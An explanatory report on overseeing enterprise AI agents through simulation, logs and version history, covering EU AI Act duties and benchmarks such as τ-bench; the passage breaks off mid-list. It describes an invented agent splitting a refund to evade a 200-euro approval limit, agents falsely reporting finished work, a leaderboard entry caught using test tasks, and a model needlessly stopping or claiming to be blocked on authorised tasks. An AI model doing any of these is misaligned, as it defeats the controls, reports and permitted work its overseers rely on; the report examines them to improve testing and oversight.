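# Supervising enterprise AI agents with simulation, execution logs and version control

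## What an enterprise agent is and what supervising it requires

An enterprise agent is a language model that a company has given instructions, tools and permissions to carry out tasks in the company's systems. Companies use them to pay refunds, answer service tickets, process invoices and change settings in business software. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can pay out the wrong sum as well as give wrong information, so somebody in the company has to be responsible for what it does.

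That person cannot watch every action. They rely mostly on simulated runs from before the release, execution logs (time-ordered records of what the agent did) and a history of the agent's versions. A version is an identified state of everything about the agent that the company can hold fixed, including its model, instructions, permissions and data sources. How much anyone can conclude from this material depends first on how an agent works.

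### The agent loop

The rest of this report uses the invented example of a retailer whose agent handles refunds. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her 60 euros back. A run is the agent's attempt to handle this request, from her first message to the final state of the retailer's systems. This run goes roughly as follows.

1. A program around the model gathers text: the retailer's instructions, a list of tools with a description of each, the customer's message and whatever has already happened in the run. It sends all of this to the model.
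2. The model returns text. This can be a reply to the customer, or it can be a tool call, which is a structured request to another program, such as "look up order 112".
3. The surrounding program checks that the agent has permission for the call, passes it to the order system and receives the result: one kettle, 60 euros, delivered on Tuesday.
4. The program adds the result to the text and sends everything to the model again. The next output may be a refund call, and the one after that a message to the customer. The loop ends when the model returns a closing message or the program reaches a limit on steps or time.

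The model never accesses the payment system directly. It produces requests, which ordinary software carries out or refuses. A company can therefore constrain an agent through instructions to the model and through permissions in the surrounding software. Instructions are part of the text the model receives, and they make some outputs more or less likely but guarantee none. If the surrounding software works properly, it blocks any call outside the agent's permissions, whatever the model has written. Instructions and permissions are part of the agent's execution logic, the written material that specifies what the agent may or must do, which also includes workflow steps and business rules.

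A fixed script could do part of the same job. It could pay if the order is less than 30 days old and the amount is at most 200 euros, and otherwise forward the case to staff. Every path through the script is in the code before it runs, so a reader can list them all. An agent's path is determined only during the run. The agent may look up the order first or ask for a photograph first, and a customer who mentions a second missing parcel in passing may trigger calls that nobody anticipated. Companies want this flexibility because customers do not write in the form that a script expects, but it also makes the agent hard to test.

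### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over

The usual software test pairs an input with an expected output. The developer runs the program on the input, and the test passes if the actual output matches the expected one. It should keep passing until someone changes the code or something the code depends on.

An agent can produce different outputs from the same input. Language models usually generate text by sampling each fragment from a range of likely ones, so the same request can lead to different wording or different tool calls. Each output then becomes part of the next input, so a small difference early in a run can grow into a large one. A single passed test is therefore weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If a fault appears in 5% of runs of a task, one test run will miss it 95% of the time. Twenty independent runs will all miss it with a probability of 0.95^20, or about 36%,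 and it takes 59 runs to bring that probability below 5%. These figures are for one wording of one task, and customers may word the same request in many other ways.

An agent's task often has no single expected output either. Comparing a run with a known correct one is unreliable, because a run that differs at every step can still pay the right customer the right sum, and one that reads almost the same can pay a different amount. The tester therefore needs a grader, which is a rule, program, model or person that decides whether a run passed and can itself be wrong.

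A passing test result can also become outdated, because the model's supplier may update the model even when the retailer's staff change nothing. In TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*, David Baum, the founder of Roval, which sells software for governing agents, describes an update that shifts the model's confidence just enough to reach a threshold the old model did not reach, so a decision goes through that the model was not supposed to make. Ordinary tests still work for the parts of the agent that are ordinary software. For example, a developer can test that the refund function pays exactly the amount in the call.

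### The split refund

The retailer's agent may approve refunds of up to 200 euros on its own. Larger refunds need approval from a member of staff. The retailer then changes one instruction to tell the agent to "resolve in one contact". When a customer later asks for a refund of 350 euros on order 114, the agent issues two refunds of 175 euros each. Its permissions allow each call, but together the refunds break the retailer's policy because no member of staff approved the 350 euros.

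### Oversight before release, during a run and afterwards

Oversight means the ability of a responsible person to understand, correct, stop or reverse what an agent does. It requires that there is such a person and that they know the agent exists. Baum, in the TechTarget interview, points out that an agent has no IP address and does not appear in a company's server inventory. Agents are also distinct from applications, since a single piece of rented software may contain several agents, some of them switched on by default. An agent often works with a user's credentials, and the system that manages those credentials does not show that software is using them 200 times an hour. Developers also build agents for their own work, move to another job and forget to switch them off. Baum has a product to sell and offers no count to support his impression that most companies cannot say how many agents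 they run, but the ways he describes of losing track of agents are plausible.

Before release, mistakes do little harm because the agent has not yet paid any customers. The responsible person can read the execution logic to look for gaps and contradictions. They can also order a simulation, which means running the agent on invented or replayed tasks with some or all of its surroundings replaced by stand-ins. The company already needs a version record at this stage, because a test result applies only to the version tested, and without a record nobody can be sure that the same version was released.

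There is much less time during a run. An agent can make several calls in the time a person needs to read one, and TechTarget's *Controlling AI models is harder than building them* warns that errors can move through workflows before anyone catches them. Tori Paulman, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, tells the magazine that having a person approve every action creates an "expensive bottleneck", because people review and correct agents when they could be doing more valuable work. She recommends that companies break workflows into parts and settle who may decide what. In the same article, Judah Phillips of Market Holdings/Squark AI describes a progression in which the system first assists, then recommends, then acts with approval, and acts alone within bounds only after it has proved reliable. The retailer's agent acts alone on refunds up to 200 euros and needs approval for anything larger.

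Most of the oversight during a run therefore comes from execution logic that someone set up beforehand, through permissions that block calls and approval steps that pause the run until a person decides. The execution log also helps if a person or a monitoring program follows it during the run and can stop the agent.

Afterwards, an investigator has to find out what happened and why, and decide what to do about it. The log records what happened. To find out why, the investigator usually needs the version history too. In Baum's example of the shifted limit, the call and the response explain little to someone who does not know what changed in the last model upgrade. The version history also lets the retailer roll the agent back to an earlier version. A rollback does not recover money the agent has already paid out, so the retailer has to use its payment system or write to the customer to get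 it back.

Teams use simulation almost entirely before release, although they can turn a logged failure into a simulated task for the next version. They use execution logic before and during a run, logs during and after it, and versions before and after it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, gives human oversight a legal meaning. It divides the duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. A retailer that buys a finished refund agent is a deployer, while one that builds its own is usually both a provider and a deployer.

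Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official online edition, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The measures have to suit the risks, the autonomy and the context of the system. The provider either builds them in or specifies them for the deployer to carry out. The people in charge must be in a position, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

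- to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine puts out;
- to interpret the output correctly;
- to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to intervene, or to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

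These provisions are easier to apply to a system that advises than to one that acts. A clerk can reverse a recommendation by ignoring it, but reversing a payment means getting the money back. Stopping in a safe state also takes some planning when an agent is halfway through a task. If it halts after issuing a refund but before cancelling the replacement delivery, the customer ends up with both. Article 14 concerns the period of use, which is shorter than the span covered by the three moments above. It is probably stricter about overseers than many company policies, because it requires the design to address their tendency to trust the machine.

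Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their whole lifetime. The records must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and they must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article sets minimum content only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where the records must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. For every other high-risk system, the level of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose", which leaves much open to interpretation. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough wherever people and AI systems share the work, because many serious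 failures lie in unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This is an interpretation of the law and not a ruling, but it is consistent with the article's requirement that logs support monitoring of the system's operation.

Deployers have duties of their own under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
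- monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions;
- suspend its use, and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, if they have reason to think that it may present a risk even when they follow the instructions;
- report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first;
- keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

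The last duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. This limits the duty for agents inside rented software, where, according to Baum, some suppliers let customers observe the agent only after an upgrade. Simulated runs and configuration histories do not appear in any of the three articles. The closest provision is Article 12's reference to substantial modifications.

All these duties concern high-risk systems, and many business agents are not high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can fall into the category. The first covers products, and safety components of products, that fall under the EU legislation listed in Annex I of the Act and need a third-party conformity assessment. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment (such as ranking job applicants),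 credit scoring of individuals and law enforcement, but not paying refunds or matching invoices. The law firm Arthur Cox notes in its summary of the draft that a system whose intended purpose matches no use in Annex III cannot be high-risk by that route. Having a person oversee a system does not take it out of the category, because the Act requires oversight of systems already in it.

A system's intended purpose depends largely on how the provider describes it, including in sales material. Under the draft, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. Under Article 25, which the draft summarises, a company that adapts a system it buys can also take on the obligations of a provider. This could happen to the retailer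 if it used a general office agent to screen applicants. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. It will not be binding even after adoption, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reports that there is no formal timetable for adopting it.

The duties do not apply yet. They were to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. According to its recitals, the duties were delayed because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late.

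Systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. The amended Article 111 contains no test for whether a reworded instruction, or a new model behind the same agent, is a significant design change. A company that wants to rely on the exemption will need at least a version history showing what it changed and when.

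## How a simulated task is built and scored

A simulation consists of a scenario, a simulated user, mock tools, the agent under test, a stopping rule and a grader. A fault in any of these can produce a wrong verdict on the agent.

### The parts of a simulation

The scenario fixes the starting situation. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for simulating users, builds each scenario from a user profile, a goal and the knowledge available to the user, such as web pages and product catalogues. For the broken kettle, the profile might describe an impatient customer who writes short messages. Her goal is to get 60 euros back, and she knows her order number but not the retailer's internal policy. The scenario also has to specify what the retailer's systems contain when she writes and the correct outcome.

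The simulated user is a language model that writes the customer's messages based on the scenario. It can answer whatever the agent asks, so the conversation may differ from run to run. It can also make mistakes. Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* that if the simulated user drifts from its goal, the error appears to be the agent's.

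Mock tools answer the agent's calls in place of the real systems. The simplest kind returns the same reply, such as "refund issued", to every call. This is not enough for a task with several steps, because the replies must be consistent with one another. If the agent refunds 60 euros and then looks up the order again, the order must show the refund. Designers therefore usually have the mock tools read and update a small shared database, as the real tools would.

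A mock tool can also be a language model. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) tested programs at the software company SAP that coordinate up to 200 specialist agents, using a language model to stand in for each specialist. The stand-in releases its prepared answer only if the request correctly identifies the machine, order or customer. The stand-in can handle requests in any wording, but it may misjudge one, introducing an error that the real system would not make.

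The agent under test should be the version the company intends to release. The mock tools also have to enforce the same limits as the real tools. If the mock payment tool accepts 350 euros in a single call, the agent never runs into the 200-euro limit and has no reason to split a refund.

In VISTA, a run ends when the simulated user terminates it or when it reaches a maximum number of turns. If the maximum is too low, runs that would have succeeded with more turns count as failures. Without a maximum, the two language models can keep exchanging thanks for a long time.

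The grader can be a program that inspects the final state of the systems, a language model that checks the conversation against written criteria, or a person. Dhanyamraju and colleagues use a language model to check whether the final answer contains expected fragments. They acknowledge that this measure does not penalise false or contradictory additions, so an agent that correctly reports a refund but invents a delivery date would receive full marks.

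The same runs can also get different scores under different scoring rules. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, publishes two figures for AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 simulated workflows in areas such as finance, sales and support. GPT-6 Astra scores 68.5% when each workflow earns credit for the share of objectives completed, with zero for any workflow in which the agent violates a guardrail. It completes every objective without a violation in only 41.6% of workflows, which is the more relevant figure for a company whose invoices have to be entirely right.

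### How simulation differs from other tests

Several other kinds of test resemble simulation, and suppliers sometimes use the terms interchangeably. The tests differ in where the agent's tasks come from and what happens to its actions.

| Method | What the agent works on | What happens to its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed question-and-answer benchmark | Prepared questions with known answers | It only answers |
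| Replay of past cases | Recorded requests and results | Testers compare them with the record |
| Simulation | Invented or adapted tasks, often with a simulated user | They change mock systems |
| Staging copy | Test cases in a separate copy of the real software | They change the copy |
| Shadow running | Real cases as they arrive | Software records them without executing them |
| Live A/B test | Real cases, divided at random between two versions | They take effect |

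A fixed benchmark can test whether a model knows the refund policy, but not whether the agent follows it after four messages from an annoyed customer. Replaying recorded conversations uses real requests, but the recording is no use once the agent departs from it. If the old agent asked for an order number and the new one asks for a photograph, the recording contains no reply to the new request. The tester can either judge that step alone or have a simulated user continue the conversation, which makes the test a simulation.

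A staging copy includes the real software's permission checks and bugs, which mock tools may lack. But the team has to reset it after every run and make sure it cannot send emails to real customers. A team can also combine staging and simulation by having a simulated user talk to an agent that works in the staging copy.

Shadow running exposes the agent to real data without letting it act. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent that screened new customers in shadow mode at a Vietnamese bank. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, until a simulation flagged a misconfigured rule that dropped the diacritics from Vietnamese names. Tuan and Sanyal present this as an argument for simulation, but it also supports using real data, because invented customers with plain English names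 would never have triggered the faulty rule. Shadow running is limited in longer tasks because the agent's actions are not carried out. If the agent tries to issue a refund, for example, it gets no real result on which to base its next step.

Only the live A/B test measures how real customers respond to the agent's actual actions. The agent's mistakes also affect those customers, so the live test makes sense only after the lower-risk tests.

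### τ-bench and the final database state

Many simulations have since adopted the design of *τ-bench* (2024), which Yao, Shinn and colleagues developed at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools that read and change a database. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent does not see. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), which used the benchmark to train agents, the original set contains 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, each worded so that the policy allows only one correct outcome.

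A retail task about returning an item proceeds roughly as follows.

1. The simulated customer writes that she wants to return part of an order.
2. The agent looks up the customer and the order, checks the return against the policy and asks her to confirm.
3. She agrees, and the agent calls the return tool, which changes the order in the database.
4. The simulated customer has nothing left to ask for and gives a stop signal.
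5. A program compares the database with the goal state that the task's writer laid down beforehand.

Neither the wording of the conversation nor the order of the agent's lookups affects the comparison, so an agent can pass by any path that leads to the right result. The comparison also needs no language model as a grader, so the same final state always gets the same verdict. However, it cannot detect a mistake that leaves the database unchanged, such as reading another customer's address out to the caller. And if the task's writer specified the wrong goal state, the program will fail every agent that does the right thing.

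Sierra has extended the benchmark twice. In τ²-bench, released in June 2025, the simulated user also has tools. In its 114 telecom tasks, the agent has to guide the customer through steps it cannot take itself, as technical support does. *τ³-Bench*, from March 2026, adds spoken conversations and a banking domain in which the agent has to find the policy across 698 documents. Some tools appear only in those documents. To resolve a disputed card payment, for example, the agent may have to find the dispute rules, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. *Learning on the Job* (2026) counts 97 banking tasks, all but one of which can be graded from the final database state without a language model.

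Scores depend heavily on the domain. Sierra reports that the best reasoning models reach about 85% on the older text domains. Spoken conversation is harder, but Sierra reports that the best voice agent's score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. In banking, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) reported about 25.5% for the best model at launch. Giving the model exactly the documents it needed raised the score only to about 40%, so finding the right documents was not the main difficulty. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The benchmark has 97 tasks, so the gap between first and third place is less than one task.

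Such scores can be misleading. The *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, maintained at Princeton University, removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the worked examples in the agent's instructions included tasks from the test. Sierra has also corrected tasks in the older domains after outside audits, including one by Amazon, found ambiguous wording and wrong expected actions, so some agents had failed for doing what the policy required. Even a valid score only measures how a model performs with Sierra's policies and tools. A retailer that wants to evaluate its own agent has to build tasks from its own policies and tools.

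### A simulated workplace

In τ-bench the customer tells the agent what she wants. Office work often arrives less directly, in an email thread that someone else has already answered or a chat message that only makes sense alongside a spreadsheet. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz et al., 2026) tests agents under these conditions in a simulated company built at Microsoft. Its benchmark, AutoBuddy-Bench, gives an agent one employee's mail, chats, calendar, files and business systems as they stand on a particular date. The agent has to work out which tasks the employee still has to do and then carry them out.

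A simulated workplace is difficult to build because everything in it has to be consistent. The generator starts from a short description of the company, adds positions with dates and access rights, and produces a history of events. It then writes the emails and documents that employees would have seen. Code calculates the correct outcome of each task from the events and the company's rules. In one example, an engineer has to choose between models from three training runs. Run B has the lowest error, but it used more training data, and the company allows comparisons only between runs on the same data. Run A is therefore the right choice, and the agent needs both the results and the rule to work this out.

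Chen and colleagues score the discovery of tasks separately from their execution. For execution, a program compares the workspace before and after the agent's session. An email counts only if it reached the right mailboxes, and a task in the business systems passes only if every named record ends in the required state and no unrelated record has changed. The agent's report that it has finished is not enough. Agents claimed to have done the work without making a change that the grader could find in 5.3% of all executions and in 27.5% of those by GPT-5.4-mini.

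The main test used 120 tasks belonging to 44 employees of one simulated company and ran each of 17 models three times. The combined score for finding and completing tasks ranged from 0.23 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.70 for Claude Opus 5.5. Weak models mostly failed to find the tasks, while the strongest ones lost most of their points during execution, particularly in business systems.

GPT-6.1 Sol found 98.9% of the tasks, more than any other model, but came seventh overall because it stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked in 41% of its executions. The benchmark authorises all changes in advance, so a model loses points when it stops. Often the questions were unnecessary, since other models completed the same tasks. But in the business systems, models frequently stopped because two requests on the same day concerned the same account and seemed to conflict. A finance manager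 might well prefer to be asked about such a conflict, but a company that chose its model by this score alone would favour models that don't ask.

### Where scenarios come from

People who know the business can write scenarios by hand. This gives them control over the details and lets them construct awkward cases that have not happened yet. But writing by hand is slow, and the corrections to τ-bench suggest that even careful writers make mistakes about what their own policy requires.

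A second source of scenarios is the company's own logs. A team can take a logged conversation, remove the personal data, reconstruct what the systems contained at the time and turn the customer's request into a goal for a simulated user. Dhanyamraju and colleagues drew their 208 scenarios from related material, namely sanitised user stories and business processes at SAP. Scenarios from logs resemble what customers ask, but they leave out requests that no customer has made yet and may miss rare but expensive types of case.

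Software can also generate scenarios from rules. Teja and colleagues produced 500 booking workflows this way and used fixed rules to convert each one into instructions, so the same workflow always yields the same text. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) relies more on a language model, which proposes a chain of database queries for each task, runs it and selects a suitable action. The task is kept only if the action can be executed and leaves the database in exactly the intended state. This check removes unsolvable tasks, but it cannot establish whether a customer would make the request.

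Tuan and Sanyal generate scenarios from an ontology, a formal description of the concepts, roles and rules in a field. For each rule, their procedure writes at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. If a rule contains a number, it adds cases just above and just below that number. For the retailer's limit, these could be refunds of 199 and 201 euros.

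A pilot published in June 2026 compared four ways of getting a language model to write scenarios. The model received either the agent's role and industry alone, a grid of invented personas and situations, text excerpts from the ontology, or the structured ontology with 30% of its regulatory constraints held back. Each method was run three times for each of five combinations of industry and country. This produced 60 test suites of 30 scenarios each, or 1,800 scenarios in total and 450 per method.

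A language model then compared the scenarios with a checklist of 125 regulatory requirements, 25 for each combination, and judged how much of the checklist they covered. The ontology suites did best, covering 48.3% on average, while the persona suites covered 33.1%. For a single suite of 30 scenarios, that is about 12 of 25 requirements with the ontology method and 8 with the persona method.

The difference from the persona method is statistically significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.0006, but the other two differences are not. Text excerpts achieved about 44.6%, and the bare prompt, which gave only the role and industry, achieved about 40.6%. Because making three comparisons raises the odds of finding a difference by chance, Tuan and Sanyal applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by three. The corrected p-values were 1.0 for the excerpts and 0.243 for the bare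 prompt. Even without the correction, the p-value for the bare prompt would have been about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The pilot therefore supports the claim that ontologies give better coverage than personas, but personas also did worse than the bare prompt.

The purpose of coverage is to find faults. Tuan and Sanyal planted 25 faults in the agents' instructions. The ontology suites exposed 40% of them when they ran, compared with 48% to 57% for the other methods, but no method had a significant advantage. When two other models wrote the scenarios, the ontology suites still had better coverage than personas, but their low rate of fault detection did not recur consistently.

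Tuan and Sanyal themselves disclose further reasons for caution. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform, one author designed both the ontology and the checklist, and in the main pilot Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote and judged the scenarios. A rule missing from the ontology also produces no scenarios, so someone has to keep the ontology up to date.

### Repeated runs and rare failures

A single score doesn't show how much an agent's results vary between runs. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all of k independent runs of the same task succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, then pass^k is p^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.9^8, or 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Pass@k, by contrast, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can pick the best of several attempts, but not a customer, who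 receives only one.

Testers estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If the agent succeeds in c out of n runs of a task, the estimate is the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If the agent passes seven of eight runs, the estimate is 7/8 or 87.5% for k = 1, 21/28 or 75% for k = 2, 35/70 or 50% for k = 4, and zero for k = 8. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

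Because of this averaging, an overall success rate is not enough to calculate pass^8. An agent with an average of 90% may succeed nine times out of ten at every task, which gives a pass^8 of 43%. It may also succeed every time at nine tasks out of ten and never at the tenth, which gives 90%. The retailer would much prefer the second agent, because it can send the tenth kind of task to its staff. In banking, Shi and colleagues found that reliability dropped sharply over repeated runs, which suggests the first pattern for at least some of the tasks.

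Rare failures are a different problem because they may not appear in the tests at all. If an agent fails in a share p of cases, n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 runs with a probability of only 4.9% (0.99^300).

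For an agent that handles 100,000 cases a year, a 1% failure rate means 1,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, but 300 runs without a failure do not rule out 1,000. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, or ten failures a year, the retailer would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and that the tasks reflect the mix of cases in actual use. Ten runs of one scenario are not independent samples of what customers want. If they tend to pass or fail together, 30 scenarios with ten runs each give an effective sample size closer to 30 than to 300, and the limit rises to about 10%.

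### Two scenarios for the split refund

The retailer could have caught the split refund before release with this scenario. A customer writes that the coffee machine in order 114 arrived broken. She wants the full 350 euros back and does not want to write again. The mock order system shows one delivered machine, 350 euros paid and no earlier refunds. The mock refund tool accepts up to 200 euros per call, as the real one does, and records each payment against the order. Another mock tool queues approval requests, which stay open until the run ends.

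The correct final state is an order with no refund and one open request for 350 euros. The grader adds up all refunds on the order and fails the run if they exceed 200 euros without approval. Two refunds of 175 euros total 350, so the agent fails.

Suppose the customer, the order and the tools stay the same, but the grader checks whether the customer has received 350 euros and whether every refund call was within the 200-euro limit. The agent that splits the refund passes both checks, while an agent that follows the policy fails because no money has arrived by the end of the run. Developers who relied on this scenario would see their scores improve after adding "resolve in one contact", the instruction that led to the split.

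The better scenario still has to run more than once on the version with the new instruction. It also covers only one conversation. If the agent pays 175 euros today and tells the customer to write again tomorrow for the rest, the grader evaluates only the first refund, which is below the limit. To catch that form of the fault, the simulation would have to keep the database between conversations and let the same customer return.

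## Whether a passed simulation predicts behaviour in use

Suppose the retailer withdraws the instruction to "resolve in one contact", and the agent then passes every scenario, including the one with the coffee machine. Someone still has to decide whether to let it deal with customers. The usual argument is that the agent passed, so it will behave well in use. This conclusion needs five premises:

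1. The scenarios cover the cases that customers bring, in roughly the right proportions.
2. The simulated users act like real ones.
3. The mock tools act like the real systems.
4. The grader is right about which runs passed.
5. The agent behaves the same way when tested as it does in use.

A single false assumption in a simulation can make the pass rate too high or too low. An overly helpful simulated customer makes the agent look better than it is, while a grader with the wrong goal state can make it look worse.

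### Whether the scenarios cover real cases

A pass rate is an average over scenarios, so it depends on how often each kind of case appears in the simulation. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 98% of simple refunds correctly but only 60% of disputed ones. If one scenario in ten is a dispute, the agent passes 94.2% of scenarios. If three real cases in ten are disputes, it handles only 86.6% of real cases correctly. The failure rate more than doubles, from 5.8% to 13.4%, even though the grader judged every run correctly.

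Logs help with the proportions because they show how often customers made each kind of request. They are less helpful for contacts that never became a proper conversation. In *When AI plays the customer*, an opinion piece in Hindustan Times, software engineer Spurthi Tallam recommends that companies also count unanswered messages, dropped calls and chats that customers abandoned after one turn. A new agent can also change what customers ask for. If customers learn that the retailer's agent pays without asking for a photograph, false claims may become more common than they were in the old logs.

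No test can show that a set of scenarios is complete. In Tuan and Sanyal's pilot, the best method covered fewer than half of the requirements on the checklist, and the checklist may have had gaps.

### Whether simulated customers act like people

The most direct way to check a simulated customer is to put a person in its place and change nothing else. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this at Carnegie Mellon University with all 165 tasks of the original τ-bench. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in conversations with an agent that ran on GPT-5.2, then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. After each conversation, the people and many of the models filled in a survey about the agent.

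Zhou and colleagues summarise the results in an index from 0 to 100, which averages six scores. Four concern behaviour: style, the amount of information in each message, requests for clarification and reactions to errors. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds with the simulator and with people, and the sixth compares their ratings of the agent. Each behaviour score is built from simple rates, such as the share of polite messages. If the rate is M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

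100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the overall index. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100. The behaviour scores compare only averages, so a simulator in which every customer is mildly annoyed could match a population in which a few are furious.

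In one retail task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number. The human participant playing the customer typed only the name and postcode and, when asked later which order it was, was not sure. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, including one saying it did not remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

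Customers like this make the agent's work easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but in up to 77.8% of those with a simulator. Most of the general-purpose models overstated the agent's success rate.

Replacing a cooperative simulator with one that is harder to please may lower the pass rate without making the simulated customer more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of simulated environments, reports that AI assistants appear to perform worse with user models trained on real users' messages, and interprets this as exposing weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. Zhou and colleagues also saw lower success rates with four models fine-tuned for user simulation or human-like behaviour, but these models scored poorly on the index. They attribute the low rates to the models' trouble following the role instructions.

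Better instructions did not help much either. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people on those tasks. But its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% among people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The experiment was small and tested only one set of instructions, so other instructions may work better.

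*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and each of four models as the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of runs when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that changed the model that simulates its customers between two releases could mistake this gap for an improvement in its agent. Seshadri and colleagues cannot tell whether the newer model plays the customer better or had already seen the public tasks during training.

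They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks. To choose these, they had run each task five times with a simulated customer, grouped the tasks into six levels by number of successes (zero to five), and taken three from each level. Simulation underestimated the agent on the hardest tasks, which had failed in all five simulated runs but succeeded 30.8% of the time with the American participants. It overestimated the agent on the moderately hard tasks, which had succeeded in three of five simulated runs but only 39.0% of the time with the American participants.

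The design causes part of the underestimate. An agent that succeeds at a task one time in five has a 33% chance (0.8^5) of failing five times in a row. Some tasks therefore reach the bottom level through bad luck and would do better in a second round, even with simulated customers. Bad luck is a poor explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, because success rates for tasks in the middle should rise in a second round towards the average for all retail tasks, which was about 68% with this simulator. But each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of the gap.

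These errors largely cancel in the overall figure. The six levels average 50% with simulated customers by construction, and the agent averaged 45.2% with the American participants, but the mean gap per level, ignoring its direction, was 15.1 points. Simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. The mean gap between simulated and real results was 20.3 points for the first group and 11.7 for the second. The agent succeeded in 39.4% of attempts by the first group and 50.6% of attempts by the second.

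Both studies found that simulated customers are too polite and that, on average, agents do somewhat better with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers sent far too few short messages, whereas Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated and human conversations were similar in length and in words per turn. Zhou and colleagues describe simulation as an "easy mode", which does not fit the finding that it underestimates agents' success on the hardest tasks. The success rates are not comparable, because the studies used different agents and selections of tasks.

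Zhou and colleagues also found some evidence in favour of simulators. They used a version of Seshadri and colleagues' measure to compare success rates by level of difficulty. Success rates with GPT-4o as the simulator differed from those with people by a mean of 9.6 points, while groups of people differed from one another by 8.1. Yet GPT-4o had one of the worst scores for style. A simulator can evidently write quite unlike a customer and still give a reasonable estimate of how often the agent succeeds.

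A simulation may still produce different kinds of failure from those that occur in use. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They held the agent alone responsible for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. In the conversations with people, the customer was most often the source of the problem, for example by misunderstanding the task or giving incomplete answers. The retailer's agent will have to cope with customers who do the same.

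### Customers who lose interest

The participants in both studies played customers with an assigned goal, whereas a real customer can decide that the matter is not worth the trouble. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Liang Chen (2026) examined this at a matchmaking company in China whose AI sales agent had held 2,790 conversations with real customers, mostly parents looking for a partner for a son or daughter. According to payment records, 793 of these customers went on to buy.

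Chen's method avoids having to compare whole conversations that have gone different ways:

1. The procedure stops a real conversation at roughly 30%, 60% and 90% of the customer's messages.
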